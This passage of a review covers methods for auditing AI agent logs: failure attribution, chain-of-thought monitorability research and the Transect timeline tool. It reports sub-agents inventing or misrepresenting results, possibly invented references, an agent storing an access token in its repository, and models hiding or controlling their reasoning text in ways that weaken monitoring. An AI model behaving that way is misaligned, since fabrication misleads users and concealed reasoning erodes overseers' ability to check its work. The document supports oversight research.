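Zhu, Wu and colleagues (2026) argue in *StepFinder* that repetitive, noisy logs interfere with a language model's reasoning, so they use a language model only to turn each step into a list of numbers representing its meaning. A small trained network then scores each step using the steps around it and which agent acted. It slightly favours early steps, because later oddities are often consequences of an earlier mistake. StepFinder took 0.61 seconds per short log, 79 per cent less than the fastest language-model method.

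StepFinder beat GPT-4o, but Claude Opus 5 later did far better on the short logs just by reading them. Noise was therefore more a problem for the older model than a permanent obstacle. However, Who&When has been public since 2025, so newer models may have seen parts of it in training.

*ReCast* (Jin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports the later test of StepFinder. The paper's own system passes the log through an open model and uses the model's internal activity at each step instead of a written verdict. It was trained on about 2,500 successful and failed runs. On two other datasets, where the training and test runs came from the same source, it found 84 and 91 per cent of the decisive steps, though one of those datasets is easier, since random guessing gets 26 per cent. Still, an operator with plenty of labelled failures from its own agents could probably do better than the Who&When figures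 suggest.

All of these tests have an important limit for auditing because every log came from a failed run. The readers only had to locate a fault, while an auditor usually has to find out whether there is one.

### The same log with links between its steps

Engineers usually use software that groups a log's entries and lets them open the ones they need, rather than reading the raw log from start to finish. In *Adaptive Influence Graphs for Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems*, Bakish, Dudai and colleagues (2026) tested whether a similar arrangement helps a language model.

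In their system, one model turns the log into a graph. Each node covers one or more steps by the same agent, and for working agents it summarises what the agent received and produced. A link joins two nodes when the later one reused something faulty from the earlier one, and each link has a note on what was reused and how that went wrong. A second model starts from a suspicious node and follows the links backwards, opening the original entries as it goes. It is told to move the blame to an earlier step only if it can confirm the link in the log.

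They compared five versions of the short logs using Claude Opus 5. One log was unavailable because the model's content filter blocked it.

| What the reader received | Decisive steps found, out of 125 |
|---|---|
| Raw log | 58 |
| Log grouped by agent, with the text unchanged | 61 |
| Grouped log with summaries and links | 65 |
| Adaptive graph and log, read in one go | 63 |
| Adaptive graph, with original entries opened on request | 69 |

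The total improvement is 11 logs, and neighbouring versions differ by only two to six. The main comparison does not include a reader that could search the raw log freely without a graph, so some of the final gain may come from free searching rather than from the graph's links.

Layout affected weaker models much more. Grouping the steps by agent, without changing their wording, raised Claude Sonnet 4's accuracy from 21 to 48 per cent and DeepSeek-V3.2's from 20 to 45. When Sonnet 4 got the step wrong on the raw log, it still named the right agent 76 per cent of the time, so grouping may have helped it mainly to pin down the exact step.

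The full system helped Sonnet 4 most with faults later in the run. For faults at step five or beyond, the model's accuracy rose from 11 per cent on the raw log to 41 per cent with the full system. The model opened several original entries in 86.5 per cent of runs and relied on the graph alone in 1.6 per cent. The graph served as an index to the log, much like the line-numbered views that Zhang and Agrawala built.

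The Magentic-One logs are closer in length to what an auditor would face. On these logs, the graph system with Opus 5 found 17 of the 58 decisive steps, compared with 15 for reading step by step and 13 for reading the whole log. That is a small gain for a method that uses more tokens than reading the raw log.

### Adding what each agent was told

The Who&When logs contain what each agent wrote but not the full prompt it received. Suppose a user asks for the price of a return flight, and a search agent reports a one-way fare. The planning agent may have passed on the wrong request, or the search agent may have ignored the right one. A reader who sees only the outputs can't tell which happened. *Seeing the Whole Elephant* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) estimates that at least 21 per cent of the Who&When failures are ambiguous for this reason.

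They built another dataset, TraceElephant, by placing software between the agents and the model to save every request and reply. It has 220 failed runs from three systems, which are a program that assembles teams of agents, a coding agent, and Magentic-One. They gave an automated reviewer the same runs with different kinds of information removed. "Inputs" are everything an agent received before it acted. "Set-up" is the overall task, the agents' prompts and tools, and the system's design and code.

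| What the reviewer could see | Responsible agent found | Decisive step found |
|---|---|---|
| Outputs only | 54% | 17% |
| Outputs and set-up | 56% | 19% |
| Outputs and inputs | 57% | 23% |
| Outputs, inputs and set-up | 66% | 30% |

The reviewer in this table could move around the log and choose which fields to retrieve. A model that received the whole log at once also improved its score for the decisive step, from 16 to 28 per cent.

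Here, a longer log made faults easier to find because it added a new kind of information. In Who&When, the longest logs had more steps of the same kind, and accuracy on them was close to zero. An extra step gives the reader another place to look for the fault, while the prompt behind an existing step may explain why that step went wrong. Together the two additions gained 13 points, more than the sum of their separate gains of 2 and 6, probably because a prompt is easier to interpret when the reader knows what the agent's job was.

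This is a good argument for logging inputs, which takes little storage if the logger saves each message only once. Chen and colleagues stress that reasoning snippets in the log do not replace the inputs. A model's explanation of its decision may be long and still omit some of them.

The results for reading methods differ from those in Who&When. When the reader had the correct answer to the task, reading the whole log at once found 28 per cent of the decisive steps, reading step by step found 17 per cent, and binary search found 13 per cent. Chen and colleagues suggest that the repeated history became too long for the step-by-step reader. The ranking of the methods also changed between GPT-4o and Claude Opus 5, so an operator should test them on its own logs with the model it plans to use.

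Even with everything recorded, the reviewer missed about 70 per cent of the decisive steps. In Magentic-One's runs, it found 8 per cent of the faults in the first third, 19 per cent in the middle third and 52 per cent in the last third. An early planning mistake may look reasonable until something later fails, while a late one tends to leave an obvious error nearby.

TraceElephant also includes working copies of the systems, so a reviewer could correct a suspected step and rerun the task from there. This raised accuracy from 30 to 33 per cent.

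The labels in TraceElephant follow a different rule from those in Who&When. If one agent invents a fact and a later fact-checking agent lets it through, TraceElephant attributes the failure to the checker, because the run was recoverable until then. Two reviewers could therefore read the same log correctly and name different steps. To get useful answers, an operator has to tell the reviewer which rule to apply.

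### Reading with and without reasoning text

Reasoning text, also called chain of thought, is another kind of detail that can expose a fault. Researchers measure its value by giving an automated reviewer the same runs with and without it. *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2026) argues that the text is worth an effort to preserve only if reviewers do clearly better with it than with actions alone. If that gap closes, either the reasoning text has become less informative or reviewers have become better at reading actions.

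In *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026), researchers gave open-weight reasoning models questions with a misleading hint and looked for any sign that the hint had influenced the answer. A reviewer who read only the final answer would miss 55.4 per cent of the cases in which the reasoning text acknowledged the hint. The figure was over 90 per cent for two of the models, although one of those results was partly due to answers cut off by a length limit.

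The reverse, where the answer mentioned the hint but the reasoning did not, happened in only 0.5 per cent of cases. A mismatch between the reasoning and the answer is therefore a useful cue for closer reading, as is a mismatch between a coding agent's report and its log.

In 11.8 per cent of the cases where the hint had an influence, neither text mentioned it. A reviewer can treat an admission in the reasoning as strong evidence of a problem, but its absence is much weaker evidence that nothing was wrong.

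*On the Chain-of-Thought Monitorability of Looped Language Models* (2026) found a similar gap in small experimental models that pass text through the same layers several times. Reviewers detected much less from the final answers than from the reasoning text or from all the messages together. In several examples, as the number of passes increased, the answer became shorter and no longer included an explanation of how a cue in the question had affected it, though the reasoning still did. The researchers chose these examples to illustrate the pattern, so the examples do not show how common it is.

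These experiments probably overstate the gap for most agents. When a model answers a question, removing the reasoning leaves the reviewer with little more than the answer. An agent's log also has commands, tool results and file changes, which may reveal the fault on their own. In the Harrow Paper run, for instance, the tool results were enough to show that the account did not match them.

### How far reviewers can rely on reasoning text

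If a model can solve harder problems without writing anything down, its reasoning text may leave out more of how it reached a decision. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests for this before companies release new models. Its *Technical primer* (2026) defines monitorability as how well people can tell what a system is doing, and whether it is working as intended, from its actions, outputs and other evidence.

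AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026) reports that several of the properties that make monitoring possible are weakening. The accompanying technical paper, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill et al., 2026), adds that some are weakening faster than the researchers expected.

One measurement uses mathematics problems that a model must solve without written working. According to *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), from the Chinese news site 凤凰网, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes. The limit for models tested earlier was about six minutes. Both figures estimate how hard the problems are, not how long the models took. An agent's work may depend more or less on written reasoning than mathematics does.

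AISI also measured how well models follow instructions about what to leave out of their reasoning text. In March 2026, OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that’s good* reported that leading models were poor at controlling this text, which made it more trustworthy as evidence. AISI found that recent models were better at controlling it than earlier ones, but still struggled when it ran to tens of thousands of words. 凤凰网 notes that these tests used explicit instructions and that AISI gave no figure for how often models control their reasoning text this way in ordinary use.

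OpenAI researchers expect the decline to continue. In *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?*, Wang, Low and colleagues (2026) found that better initial training and some changes in model design make models better at reasoning without writing it out. Reinforcement learning, and training on text written by other models, can increase a model's control over what it writes. The researchers call both measures imperfect proxies for monitorability, since neither directly counts the faults a reviewer would miss. Repeating the comparison with and without reasoning text on each new model would measure the decline more directly.

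Many logs lack the original reasoning text because some providers return only a summary, often written by another model. A summary may omit the one sentence that explains a bad decision, and findings from studies of original reasoning text may not apply to summaries. Logs should therefore label reasoning text as original or summarised, so that a reviewer who finds no mention of a problem knows whether a summary may have left it out.

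## A 13-million-token research run reviewed through a timeline

An automated reviewer can misjudge a step, so a person needs a quick way to check its verdicts against the log. Transect, an open-source program developed largely at the UK's AI Security Institute, draws a timeline of a run and links everything on it to the matching part of the log. In *Transect*, Pilditch, Voudouris and colleagues (2026) demonstrate the program on one long attempt by AI agents to write a machine-learning paper.

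### The run

*Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) describes the "shadow evaluations" from which the task came. In a shadow evaluation, an agent receives the research question of a paper that is not yet public, and the paper's own authors grade what it produces. This question was about models that make predictions from tables of data. These models can become less accurate without warning when new data differ from their training data. The agent had to invent a detector that would raise an alarm when such a change reduced accuracy but ignore harmless changes, then write a manuscript fit for a leading conference.

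The lead agent ran on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7. It made 554 tool calls and launched 79 sub-agents to do parts of the work. A human operator sent 57 messages, mostly to sort out permissions and other practical problems. The software performed eight context compactions, replacing older parts of an agent's history with a summary because the model can read only so much at once. The agents generated almost 13 million tokens, 89 per cent of which came from the sub-agents.

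At three quarters of a word per token and an assumed reading speed of 250 words per minute, reading everything would take

$$\frac{13{,}000{,}000 \times 0.75}{250 \times 60} = 650 \text{ hours}$$

or about sixteen working weeks. A reader would go more slowly through code and could skip repeated text, so this is only a rough figure. The lead agent's share alone would take about 72 hours. For comparison, *assuring agent safety evaluations by analysing transcripts* covers 6,390 runs on cybersecurity tasks, many with logs of over 10,000 words. This single run is as long as almost a thousand logs of that length.

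Kirgis and colleagues report in *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* that they spent over a hundred hours analysing logs from their own runs. At the same reading speed, a hundred hours would cover 15 per cent of a 13-million-token run.

### From log to timeline

Transect works in five stages.

| Stage | What Transect does |
|---|---|
| Ingest | Converts the log to a standard format and numbers the agents' outputs, or "turns", in order |
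| Select | Picks the task and the attempts to analyse |
| Scan | Extracts recorded events and has a language model label behaviour |
| Store | Saves the results in tables that share the same turn numbers |
| Render | Draws the timeline and links it to the source turns |

Turn numbers give the order of events but not the time between them, so neighbouring turns may be seconds or hours apart. In the second stage, Transect picks the earliest successful attempt unless the user chooses one, a default that would suit few auditors.

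The scanning stage uses two kinds of scanner. Structural scanners extract what the log already records, such as operator messages, compactions and the launch of each sub-agent. Judged scanners use a language model to interpret what an agent was doing. Here the judge was Claude Opus 4.7, the same model as the agent. It labeled each of the lead agent's 580 outputs with one of ten research activities, such as "Debugging" or "Writing up", or with "Other". A second scanner used categories specific to this paper.

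The judge labelled every output five times, with up to three outputs on either side for context. The timeline shows the most common label for each output, above a grey strip that darkens where the five labels differed.

In the Santa Barbara handbook's terms, these labels are coding and the source turns are the transcript. Transect keeps the two apart, as the handbook recommends, and stores each label with the definitions and individual answers it is based on. A second reviewer can therefore apply different categories to the same log. GAT 2 starts with a simple transcript and adds detail, whereas Transect starts with the full log and builds a simpler view from it. The operator has to keep the log, because a report generated without it has no excerpts to open.

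### Looking for new ideas

A reviewer might want to know whether the agent thought of new approaches to the problem. On the timeline, only two of the 580 outputs are labelled "Hypothesising", which covers proposing a new mechanism, approach or explanation. Another 56 are labelled "Reflecting" and 27 are labelled "Evidence interpretation".

The reviewer can then open the two turns. In both, the lead agent plans to derive theoretical results for a detector it has already proposed, and hands the work to a sub-agent. The original proposal must be elsewhere, either in a turn with a different label or in a sub-agent's work, which is a reason to doubt the count of two. Pilditch and colleagues acknowledge that a scanner that gives each output a single label may miss ideas that come up during other work.

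The obvious next step is to read the 83 turns labelled "Reflecting" or "Evidence interpretation", since new ideas could easily appear there and the judge was less consistent about those labels. This would take about ten hours if the turns are of average length. Pilditch and colleagues do not report doing this.

They also counted how many tokens went to each activity, using the categories specific to this paper.

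| Activity | Tokens | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewing its own manuscript | 7.8 million | 54% |
| Writing the manuscript | 2.9 million | 20% |
| Engineering unrelated to the research | 2.2 million | 15% |
| Thinking of solutions | 22,000 | 0.15% |
| Everything else | about 1.6 million | 11% |

These counts include new text the models read as well as text they wrote, which may be why they exceed 13 million. The agent began with a long stretch of setting up tools and permissions. It then did much of its early reading, alternated between building tests and running them, and finished with repeated rounds of writing and review. Sub-agents working on citations used about 5 million tokens, mostly in those last rounds. The agent therefore probably searched the literature more to support its text than to find ideas.

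The small figure for thinking of solutions has the same weakness as the count of two. Transect counts a sub-agent's tokens under whatever the lead agent was doing when it launched the sub-agent. If a sub-agent had a new idea while helping with the manuscript, its tokens would count as writing.

Kirgis and colleagues provide some outside evidence from an apparently separate attempt at the same question, which used the newer Claude Opus 4.8. According to their reading of the logs, that agent considered six approaches, rejected them all within fourteen hours, and never changed direction in the more than four days that remained. The paper's original authors thought its early ideas were reasonable, but the agent gave them up after only small tests, largely on artificial data.

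This makes it more believable that the Opus 4.7 agent also spent little effort on new ideas after an early stage. A reviewer could see from a timeline of activities when the agent stopped proposing ideas, but would have to read the experiments to learn that they were too weak to justify rejecting anything. The two analyses are not fully independent, because three of the four people who wrote *Transect* also worked on the earlier study and knew its conclusions.

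### Following work between agents

Transect normally labels a sub-agent by the instructions it received. A sub-agent that was told to survey the literature but spent its time debugging would still have a literature label. An experimental setting, off by default, also gives the judge excerpts of the sub-agent's work.

The difference matters when sub-agents produce 89 per cent of the text. In their own runs, Kirgis and colleagues found five instances of sub-agents inventing or misrepresenting results. The lead agent caught all five, but labels based on instructions would have been the same either way.

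Pilditch and colleagues examined this run more closely with a structural scanner they wrote to trace shared files. It found 922 cases in which one session read a file that another had written, two thirds of them in the manuscript's folder. It linked one critical review of the manuscript to a sub-agent with instructions to fix five major and four minor problems. The log shows that this sub-agent opened the review, and the judge labelled the access "responding to assessment" all five times. A reviewer would still have to read the later edits to find out whether the sub-agent fixed any of the problems.

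The purpose of 558 of the 922 accesses remained unclear, partly because the records were incomplete. The scanner skipped some commands and direct messages, and Pilditch and colleagues recommend that future logs include file versions, what each agent saw when it read a file, and what each sub-agent sent back.

One of their most useful checks, which needed no labels, was looking up the manuscript's references in three public registries. They could not confirm 18 of 46, compared with 4 of 69 in the human researchers' paper. A missing entry does not prove that the agent invented the reference, but a reviewer could look up all 18 in an afternoon.

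### Testing the labels

All five answers agreed for 82 per cent of the lead agent's outputs. If each answer had the same chance $p$ of being right and the errors were independent, unanimous correct answers would be this common when

$$p^5 = 0.82, \quad \text{so } p \approx 0.96$$

But the errors are unlikely to be independent, because one model read the same text five times. If it always mistook a new idea for routine engineering, all five readings would agree on the wrong category. Using several models would help only where they make different mistakes. Transect also lets a user replace the category names with neutral codes and rerun the judge, which can show whether the judge was responding more to the names than to the definitions.

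To measure accuracy, people would have to label some of the turns themselves. Transect is built on Meridian Labs' *Inspect Scout*, which can compare a scanner's labels with human ones, but the case study has no human labels. A person could easily check the two turns labelled "Hypothesising", but looking for ones the judge missed would take longer. Even if someone read 100 of the other 578 turns, chosen at random, and found no new ideas, the judge could still have missed about 15.

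The built-in scanner for dividing a run into phases needs such a check even more, because it receives message excerpts of at most 300 characters, while Pilditch and colleagues' judge read each output in full. The judge model (the first one listed, if there are several) then writes a headline and summary for each phase, and agreement about the labels is not evidence that they are accurate.

A list of categories can also hide an unexpected problem. In one of Kirgis and colleagues' runs, the agent saved an access token, which works like a password, in its code repository. A timeline of research activities would probably show that step as ordinary engineering. Adding an "Other" category would not help, because the step fits an existing category.

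By contrast, experts in *How Do Agents Fail on AutoResearch* (2026) read complete records of research runs without a checklist and noted the failures they saw. The researchers built categories from these notes, had an automated judge apply them to 800 runs, and measured the judge's agreement with the human labels. They were less confident in categories that required judging how well an agent had thought, and "Hypothesising" may be similarly hard to judge. An auditor could combine the methods by reading a few runs without a checklist before fixing the labels for a timeline.

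Events that are close together on a timeline can also mislead. A new phase began within three steps of 18 of the 57 operator messages, but this does not show that the operator often changed the agent's direction. The run had 129 phases, or one every four or five turns. If they were spread at random, a new phase would follow within three steps of any given point about half the time. The observed share is only about a third, probably because many of the messages came during the long opening stretch. Pilditch and colleagues present the counts as coincidences and do not claim that the messages caused anything.

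### Whether reviewers find more faults

Pilditch and colleagues say they did not measure whether Transect saves reviewers time, helps them miss less or improves their decisions. No later study appears to have measured this either, so the case study shows a way of working whose benefit is unknown.

Tests of similar displays are mildly encouraging. *DiLLS* (Sheng, Lin and colleagues, 2026) organised the log of a faulty team of agents into three layers, from the overall plan down to individual operations. Twelve developers used both this display and a simpler one that showed only the operations. With the layers, they identified more potential errors and found the work less demanding. However, the higher count could mean that they found more real faults or that they raised more false alarms.

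*From Watching to Steering* (Yan, Lei and colleagues, 2026) likewise reports that people diagnosed coding agents' errors more accurately and quickly with an interactive view of the run than with ordinary logs. Two smaller studies offer weaker evidence. The five people who tried *TraceView* (2026) rated it more efficient than raw logs, but that was only their opinion. In *Graphectory Viewer* (2026), five people were told which features to find, such as a command repeated at least 20 times, so the study didn't test whether they would notice faults themselves.

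Operators could test Transect against an ordinary searchable log, using old runs with known faults. Some of the faults should fall outside the timeline's categories, and one group of reviewers should use the timeline without the model's labels. Pilditch and colleagues note that their case study cannot separate the value of the labels from the value of making a long log easier to navigate. Results from the group without labels would show whether reviewers need them.
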